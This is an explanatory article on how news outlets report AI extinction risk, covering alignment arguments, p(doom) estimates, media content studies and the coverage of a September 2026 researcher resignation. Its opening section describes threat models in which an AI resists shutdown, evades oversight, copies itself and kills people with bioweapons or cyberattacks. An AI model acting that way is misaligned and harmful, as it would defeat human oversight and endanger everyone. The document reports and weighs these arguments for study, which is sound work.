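# AI Extinction Risk in the News and on Screen, and How Filmmakers Consult AI Researchers

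## The claim that AI could end humanity, and how it reached the public

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Several leaders in the field consider it a serious possibility, and some put the chance at one in ten or more. Other researchers regard it as poorly supported speculation. The dispute began among mathematicians and philosophers. Most people now know it from news reports and films, so journalists and screenwriters have chosen which parts of it the public hears about.

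### Why some researchers expect the worst, and why others do not

The argument starts from a problem familiar to programmers, which is that a machine pursues the goal its makers actually gave it, and this may differ from the goal they had in mind. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the work of making the two match. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) gives an example from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. A company tells a system to sell more fertility treatment, and the system learns to encourage people to put off having children, because some of them will need treatment later. The system could learn to do this without any ill intent, just by getting better at raising sales.

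The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme example of the same fault. He imagined a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the Earth apart for raw material. The AI could kill people without hating them, because their bodies contain matter it could use and it could also use other resources they need to survive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the best-known version of this point, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California: "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

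Researchers who fear extinction doubt that people could switch off and fix a very capable AI system as they do faulty software. A machine can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, so one that plans ahead has a reason to prevent shutdown, whatever its goals are and even if it has no fear of death. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what such a system might do: evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown, and then develop biological weapons or cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack.

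The last part of the argument is about speed. AI research is mental work, so a good enough system could do it. If each generation of AI helps build a better one, capability might climb faster than people can inspect or correct it. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Many researchers also worry about a more familiar danger, that people will use powerful AI as a weapon, which could happen even if the AI obeys its users.

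The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker finds the paperclip story incoherent. He says it assumes that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would foolishly give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine able to rearrange matter would fail to understand what its makers meant. The usual answer to the point about the machine is that a system could know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue what they trained it to pursue. Pinker's point about the people is harder to refute by argument because it depends on how carefully companies test their products when they are racing one another. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the step about shutdown because he thinks a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself.

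*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, considers three further objections. The first is that humanity will have several chances to step in before anything irreversible happens. The second is that the danger comes from familiar human failings, which people could address directly. The third, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction draws public concern away from harms AI causes now. The analysis notes that the distraction hypothesis lacks empirical support and finds all three objections too weak to justify setting the risk aside, though their weakness does not establish that AI could end humanity.

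Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, a habit of describing machines as if they were people, and hardly any attention to who owns and runs the infrastructure that AI needs. Their review deliberately excluded books, blogs and commentaries, where much of the argument is made. They also accept that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe.

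Sceptics' objection that AI is too immature to threaten anyone's existence is weaker now than when Kevin Roose reported it in the New York Times story *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). AI has since become much better at working autonomously, hacking and doing AI research. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote under a mandate from governments, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

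### What a p(doom) of 10% refers to

Existential risk covers extinction as well as outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, or in which civilisation collapses and never recovers. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, for instance, describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people slowly lose influence over economies and governments. Philosophers have not agreed on how to define existential risk. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches, only one of which is based on extinction.

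The shorthand p(doom) blurs these distinctions. It stands for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and it began as jargon in online forums before the press took it up in 2023. The statistical notation makes the number look like a measurement, though there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. News reports often quote the estimate of 10% to 20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. But Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is making "a wild guess".

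People also guess about different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported a figure that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave in September 2026, after a colleague's resignation set off a wave of coverage. A few months earlier, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) had collected estimates from a standing panel of experts, using a defined event and fixed dates. The table compares these with two other much-quoted numbers, one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

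| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Axios | over 10% | all humans die | the next decade | none stated |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | AI progress is rapid up to 2030 |
| The same panel | 2% | the same | by 2100 | AI progress is slow |
| Amodei, in Axios | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |
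| Median AI researcher, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 5% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | none stated |

A headline could report both Hubinger's estimate and the median expert's as "10%". Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies by about 2036, while the median expert's is the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans within a few years. Even on that assumption, the same panel's median for the period to 2030 was 1%. The size of the event matters as much as the date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out that literal extinction means killing every person on Earth, which is hard to do even on purpose, whereas he can think of many ways to kill one per cent.

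The same person can give several of these estimates. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, published estimates of a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most humans die. Lists of p(doom) figures put him at 50%. Some lists put Hinton at 50% and others at 10% to 20%, because his own impression is the higher figure but he lowers it to account for colleagues who disagree.

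The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. The 2023 survey used three versions of the extinction question, and the share of respondents who gave more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version. For the version in the table, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, which the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience beforehand. The event was about AI catastrophe, so the people who attended are a poor sample of any wider group.

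### From a radio talk to a bestseller, 1951 to 2025

Alan Turing described an early form of this worry to British radio listeners on 15 May 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk of about twenty minutes on the BBC's Third Programme, he argued that a suitably programmed computer could count as a brain. Near the end, he considered what position people would be in if a machine came to "think more intelligently than we do". He expected the species to feel "greatly humbled", even if people stayed in control by cutting the power at the right moments. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and did not mention anyone being killed.

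The audience was small. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, estimates that a typical Third Programme broadcast had around 90,000 listeners, and found only one review of Turing's talk, by a critic who disliked the idea of a thinking machine but was not frightened by it. Turing was blunter in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, in which he said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave it on a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester for its more popular Home Service.

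A mass news audience heard the claim in the autumn of 2014 from two famous men who did not work on AI. On 24 October, an audience member at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked one of them, Elon Musk, about AI. Musk guessed that it was humanity's biggest existential threat and added, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported from the event. The Washington Post reported the remark, Kedmey (2014) rewrote the Post's report for TIME as *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, and Fortune republished the TIME article. The headline quoted the demon remark, while Musk's call for international regulation appeared in a line near the end.

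Stephen Hawking's warning was just as incidental. In an interview that the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014, he answered a question about his new communication software by saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) also included the more hopeful view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. A day later, AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened the scenario to the "Terminator" movies, which the BBC's report did not.

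By 2023 some of the people building AI were also warning that it could end humanity. In March, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Musk, though few came from the leading AI companies. They warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In May Hinton left Google and explained his fears to the New York Times.

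On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". More than 350 people signed, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept it short so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign it. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a comparison of size that the signatories had not quite made.

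National outlets carried the sentence within hours, including ABC News in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023). BBC's *AI threats* (2023) recounts that a British television presenter who interviewed one of the worried researchers that week admitted the subject made him think of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, gave a less flattering explanation for the spread, quoted in the news digest OODA Loop: "Ghost stories are contagious."

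Two publications in 2025 presented the argument to the public at length. In April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027" online, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In one of its two endings, the resulting systems wipe out humanity with biological weapons. Roose wrote about the scenario in the New York Times. In September Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" with the trade publisher Little, Brown, and the book reached the New York Times bestseller list.

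### Agenda setting and framing

News coverage can influence which issues people think about even when it doesn't change what they think of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named this effect agenda setting in 1972, after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues those voters ranked as important closely matched the issues the news had covered most. The match could not show whether the coverage or the voters' concern came first, so later researchers turned to experiments. With AI, too, the sequence of events is only suggestive. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note. The phrase had reached the top of European politics, but she may have got it from advisers rather than a newspaper.

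Once an issue is in the news, framing is the selection and emphasis that reporters use to convey what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement is a good example because two large American newspapers covered it on the same day. Roose presents the problem as a dangerous technology and the news as insiders speaking publicly about it. In his story, Hendrycks calls the statement a "coming-out" for people who had worried in private. The proposed remedies are licences for developers and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear power.

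The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) also prints the sentence and names the signatories, then turns to their motives. A technology writer observes that the Center's funding is opaque and wonders whether the campaign serves executives who want to help write the rules. The paper adds that social media companies had made similar calls for regulation, and it quotes its columnist Brian Merchant, who argues that "apocalyptic doomsaying" is good marketing for someone in the position of OpenAI's chief executive. This version shifts attention from how to control AI towards who profits from the alarm. Both papers reported the facts accurately, and neither was wholly one-sided. Roose also remarks on the oddity of executives warning against a product they are "furiously racing" to build.

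Two articles can illustrate a frame but cannot show how common it is. To measure that, researchers use content analysis, in which they code a large sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. Others use discourse analysis, reading a few texts closely to see whom they present as authoritative, credible or to blame. Evidence on how the coverage affects its audience comes from opinion polls and from survey experiments, in which researchers show respondents different material at random and compare their answers. Scholars have studied films and their viewers in similar ways. Evidence on how the films were made is more anecdotal, since it rests largely on the recollections of directors, writers and science consultants. Grant records and production credits show who provided money but seldom what effect it had.

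## What counts of news articles show

Extinction and similar risks appear in about 3% of articles on AI, in a count that covers outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. That small share can still mean many stories, because the number of articles on AI has grown so fast. The figure also depends on which articles the researchers collected and what they counted as an extinction story.

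### How researchers make a count

Researchers first choose which outlets and dates to cover, depending on whose reading they want to study. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, used a year of articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal because such papers can influence decision-makers. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted the news that most people see, so they used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, including CNN, the Daily Mail and The Times of India.

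The 27-country count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with 1.2 million links and cut these to 163,314 by keeping only national news outlets and dropping satire, conspiracy sites and the like. Paywalls and dead pages stopped them from downloading most of the text, which left 42,853 articles, all in English and 43% of them American.

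Search terms affect the counts as much as the choice of outlets does. Allaham and colleagues used 41 terms, including "driverless car", "virtual reality" and "weapons system" as well as "ChatGPT". Such a broad list brings in articles that contain little about AI in general, which lowers the share of any particular risk. Vicsek and colleagues kept an article only if the database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph dealt with it, which left them with 208 articles.

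The researchers then write a codebook that defines each category for the coders. Allaham and colleagues count both human extinction and the collapse of civilisation as "existential risks", and their examples include a loss of control over AI that leads to war, so the share for extinction alone is probably below 3%.

Two people who code the same articles will agree on many of them by luck, especially when a category is rare. Suppose that 3 of 100 articles mention extinction, and that one coder finds all three while the other carelessly marks every article "no". They still agree on 97 articles. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the coders' disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the two coders in the example score about 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.80. The three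 graduate students who coded the American newspapers for Vicsek and colleagues generally exceeded that.

A set of 42,853 articles is too large to code this way, so larger projects give most of the coding to a language model. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to pick out the articles that describe an effect of AI, write a one-sentence summary of each harm or risk they report, and sort the summaries into categories. To test the sorting, two of the researchers coded 1,060 summaries themselves, agreeing with each other at an alpha of 0.97, and compared the model's labels with their own.

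The researchers labelled 38 summaries in the test sample as existential risks. GPT-4o found about 36 of them, a recall (the share of true cases found) of 0.95. It also gave that label to about 12 other summaries, so its precision (the share of its finds that are true cases) was 0.75. It therefore overcounted existential risks in the test sample by about a quarter. The error may be smaller across the whole collection, since GPT-4o labelled 3.5% of all summaries as existential, close to the 3.6% that the researchers labelled that way in their sample.

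The published instructions also contain an error. They pair the label for existential threats with the definition of another category, about unequal access to AI. If the researchers ran the instructions as printed, the model must have relied on the label's name, and it still found nearly all the right cases.

### How often extinction comes up

Most articles about AI report no harm or risk. GPT-4o found a harm or risk in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles. Allaham and colleagues give the share of those 16,312 that mention each kind of risk, and the last column of the table shows these figures recalculated as shares of all 42,853. An article can mention several risks, so the shares overlap.

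| Category | Examples | Share of articles that report a harm or risk | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, biased systems | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
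| Existential | extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risks rank fifth of six here, but the rank is less informative than the share because it depends on how the categories are drawn. The researchers began with twelve broad categories and dropped the six that GPT-4o recognised poorly. If all twelve are kept and summaries are counted instead of articles, existential risks rank ninth. The societal category also combines six narrower ones, from unemployment to defamation, while the existential category contains only one. In the sample that the researchers coded by hand, which used 30 narrow categories, existential risks ranked eighth, one summary ahead of discrimination and bias.

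Among articles that report a harm or risk, the share that mention existential risks varies somewhat by region and politics. It was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America, and it was lowest in Africa. It was 9.1% for outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check places on the right and 6.8% for those it places on the left. The share was 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but that figure is based on very few articles.

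In a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at politics. They analysed 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, of which 12,385 reported a harm or risk. They used the same news database and dates as in the 27-country paper, so the two papers aren't independent checks on each other. GPT-4o did better this time, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-coded summaries. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

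This time the researchers took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. None of its seven main categories is extinction. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which about 19% of the 12,385 articles mention. It covers AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, but also chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. A story about terrorists who use AI to build a biological weapon is counted under "malicious actors & misuse" instead. The 19% therefore doesn't show how often the news mentions extinction.

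Right-leaning American outlets wrote about misuse in 43.1% of their articles on AI risks, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets, and about discrimination and toxic content in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. Left-leaning outlets wrote more often about economic and environmental harm, at 36.7% compared with 25.7%.

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often covered different problems under the same category of risk. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had flagged as a carjacking suspect. On system safety, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could annihilate humankind.

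That fits the gap between 9.1% and 6.8% in the 27-country paper, but the evidence for a partisan difference over extinction is weak. The researchers base the contrast within the safety category on selected quotations and give no counts. Only about 460 of the nearly 8,000 American articles came from right-leaning outlets, and Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller published roughly three-quarters of those.

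Before ChatGPT, elite American newspapers hardly mentioned extinction. Vicsek and colleagues analysed 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022, so their 2026 paper describes coverage from before the generative AI boom. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and about a quarter raised bias or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Somewhat more, 9%, mentioned unforeseen risks or AI as a runaway train. Only five mentioned mass unemployment. The word "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and the articles that used it tended to criticise it as hype.

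Few counts reach into 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 large outlets in 45 countries and territories. Sanchis works for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for communications departments. "AI as an existential threat" was one of the 16 storylines the report followed, but it was not among the top four, which were AI as a "productivity miracle", the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between countries. Another storyline, "AI is out of control", probably includes some articles that Allaham and colleagues would have labelled existential.

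Sanchis also found that the tone of coverage worsened, with positive articles down from 57% in 2025 to 47%, but extinction does not seem to be the reason. The loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, and in the first half of 2026 the emphasis moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The sample ends in June, three months before the wave of extinction stories in September.

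### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with articles from the six months after it, 5,846 in all. Their method comes from linguistics, where a "frame" is the typical situation that a word calls up, together with the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a situation with a speaker and a topic. This meaning of "frame" is narrower than the one used in the study of journalism. The researchers used software to label the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mention AI, then picked out the frames related to danger, such as warnings, risks, weapons and crime.

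The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The warning frame became about three times as common relative to other frames. These figures include sentences in which AI protects people from danger, so two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One annotator found that the share in which AI was the source of danger rose from 35% to 64%, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%.

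Many of the sentences behind that increase concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in school exams rather than extinction. But the share of danger sentences about vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. A sentence that mentions only "the dangers of AI" may refer to extinction or to no particular danger, and the coding does not separate the two. The collection stops on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement, so it covers the open letter from March and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

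*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of 1,682 headlines about AI from the same twelve months, had less uniform results. The headlines came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the first half of the period to 1,409 in the second. An index of "AI anxiety" rose by 61% in the regional papers but fell by 7% in the national ones.

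That fall does not mean that national papers ran fewer frightening headlines, because the index combines nine features. One is whether GPT-4o classified a headline as presenting AI as a danger, for instance as something that "can uprise and escape human control". Others are question marks, pronouns, the future tense and how easy the headline is to read, so a harmless question about next year's phones could score quite high. The nine features are not very consistent with each other either, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, where 0.7 is a common minimum. The regional increase is also shaky because some regional papers had run very few headlines on AI before ChatGPT. At the Münchner Merkur, the number grew almost 38-fold.

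Headlines are also a poor way to find articles that mention extinction. An editor can put the licensing of AI companies in the headline of an article that mentions extinction only in the sixth paragraph, or put extinction in the headline and licensing further down. Ryazanov and colleagues searched full articles, so they would have caught both.

### Share and volume

In an invented example, news outlets publish 1,000 articles on AI in one year, and 40 of them (4%) discuss extinction. A few years later they publish 10,000, of which 200 (2%) do. The share has halved, but the number has risen fivefold. Someone could cite these figures to argue either that reporters are losing interest in extinction or that they write about it more than ever.

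Extinction's share of all news is also useful. If the outlets publish 100,000 articles on every subject in each of the two years, extinction goes from 0.04% of the news to 0.2%. A person who reads the same number of randomly chosen articles each year would come across it five times as often. This is the relevant share for agenda setting, because AI competes for attention with wars and elections. The share of AI articles instead measures how often extinction comes up when the news covers AI.

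Extinction does not dominate the coverage of AI in either year, appearing in 4% of the articles in the first and 2% in the second. "Marginal" is a fair description of that 2% share, but it is misleading about the number of stories, which rose from 40 to 200.

The real figures also show that extinction did not dominate this coverage. The 7.2% that Allaham and colleagues report comes to about 1,180 articles in 34 months, or slightly more than one a day, though their collection leaves out most of the articles they found. Articles about societal risks were seven times as common. But a 34-month average can hide a short burst, and extinction may well have led the news about AI in the days after the 22-word statement.

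In the ChatGPT study, the number of articles with danger language grew far more than their share of AI coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues collected an average of 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. (In their abstract, they describe a tenfold rise, but these averages give a little over sixfold.) Articles with danger language made up 37.7% of the total before the launch and 44.8% after it, or about 50 and 377 articles a month. Their share grew by about a fifth, and their number more than sevenfold. A reader who felt surrounded by alarming stories in the spring of 2023 was right, even though the mix of AI stories had changed much less.

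The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has the same problem with its monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news reports. According to its website, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A talk on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), gives a slightly different result, with the number of reported incidents rising and their rate holding steady. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes some as declining. This refers to their share, so a declining theme can still have more articles than before.

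Some counts can show only each storyline's share of coverage. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) reports on 12,000 articles from 2025, or 1,000 a month. The company's sample for the first half of 2026 also averages 1,000 a month, so CARMA appears to have used a quota. If so, the two samples can show whether a storyline's share grew, but not whether outlets published more about it.

Newspaper archives are more useful for tracking volume over a longer period. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles with AI as a main subject from 2010 to 2024 in the three newspapers they studied. There were few until 2015, after which the number climbed to a peak in 2019, dipped, and rose sharply in 2023. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) likewise finds that articles about AI risks made up a low share of The Wall Street Journal before 2016. The press worried about AI before either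 rise, though. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, in which concern about losing control of AI grew alongside hopes for its use in healthcare.

### Whom reporters quote

Studies have found for years that reporters covering AI rely heavily on the industry. In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, examined how British outlets covered AI. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Rasmus Nielsen, then the institute's director, later contrasted these figures with independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that journalists feed an "AI panic". In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he concluded that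 coverage was mostly industry-led and positive. He also cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI favourably and focused on economics.

The American newspapers followed the same pattern in 2021 and 2022. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company, 35 cited a politician or official, and eight cited an activist. Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Its makers, including those at universities, counted as having a stake. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake.

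Those numbers do not prove that sources determine the tone, because the subject of a story could explain both. For example, a reporter who covers a product launch will call the company, but one who investigates a wrongful arrest may not. In about a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake, harms still outweighed benefits because the journalists added their own criticism. This happened much more often at The New York Times than at The Wall Street Journal.

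A few chief executives now get much of the coverage. In CARMA's sample for 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic received 4%. Sanchis found that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators in the first half of 2026 and generated the most positive coverage. Amodei had become much more visible by then, after Anthropic's disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI.

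Some AI executives, including Altman and Amodei, have warned of extinction, so an article that quotes only company leaders could be a product announcement or a warning about the end of humanity. With most other technologies, reliance on industry sources would be a reason to expect little about catastrophe. The sample of Vicsek and colleagues has too few extinction articles to show whom such stories usually quote.

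### Prominence, reach and readers

These counts give every article equal weight. Allaham and colleagues told GPT-4o to summarise all the negative effects that an article describes, so a sentence about extinction near the end of a story on chip exports counts as much as a front-page report. The instructions also did not distinguish between a warning that the writer endorses and one that the writer quotes to dismiss it. Vicsek and colleagues were slightly stricter. Their coders treated possible and certain harms alike but left out any that the article called unlikely.

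The counts also don't account for audience size. *An Alien in the Newsroom* reports 342 million monthly visits to The Guardian's website and 35.7 million to that of La Voz de Galicia, a regional paper in Spain, yet the index gives their headlines equal weight. Researchers could weight articles by traffic, but they would still miss people who get their news from television, podcasts or social media.

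Counts of news articles do not measure how coverage affects readers, because public opinion may not follow the tone of the news. The share of AI coverage that was positive fell by ten percentage points between 2025 and 2026, but the share of people who told CARMA's pollsters that they trusted AI rose from 26% to 30%.

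## Close readings of extinction stories, and the coverage of September 2026

Counts of articles rarely show whether a reporter endorsed a warning about extinction, mocked it or passed it on without checking. Close reading can show this, but usually one person chooses and interprets the texts, with no second coder to check the interpretation. Close reading works best when many outlets report the same few sentences, because most of the differences between their stories must then come from the reporting.

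In September 2026, a few posts on the social network X drew well over 100 million views and led to several television interviews and a good deal of political comment.

### A resignation and its audience

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.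 He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first of the posts appeared, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Paddo takes this as a sign of an ordinary embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time. Axios reported more than 110 million views that week, and by 13 September paddo found 169 million. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people than that saw the post, and some of them will have scrolled past it.

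Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Fortune).

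Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Nolan also reported that it hoped to list them by about mid-October, which might value the company at close to $2 trillion. Many people therefore read Hubinger's post either as a terrible mistake by someone who should have kept quiet or as what Axios called "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

Television covered the story within a day. On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure, and Hinton called it "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball cites this exchange in his October essay for Prospect, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, as an example of how few questions journalists ask such sources. Coxon appeared on CNN, PBS and Fox News. Entertainment sites also covered the story. Comic Sands' *Anthropic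 Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) called his posts an "Alarming Rant" and used a screenshot of his CNN interview as the picture.

Politicians responded almost as fast. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a ban on superintelligence, arranged to brief other senators the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders had been working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, so only part of this activity can count as a response to the resignation.

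On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed on the danger but differed over the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, called for slower progress but ruled out a halt to training.

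By the end of September, some writers had turned from the warning to how the press had handled it. On 24 September, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused reporters of spreading industry fiction. Ball's essay followed on 7 October. Two days later Fortune, which had covered the resignation from the first morning, published the commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026).

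### Whom the reports presented as experts

Reporters gave the two Anthropic researchers very different ranks. The BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), described Hubinger as "a top safety researcher". Stanciuc called him "a serving executive". The newsletter writer Jack Hopkins called him Coxon's boss in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), although Coxon trained models and Hubinger runs a safety team. Ball, who wanted to show how little authority the pair had, wrote that they "might be mere foot soldiers".

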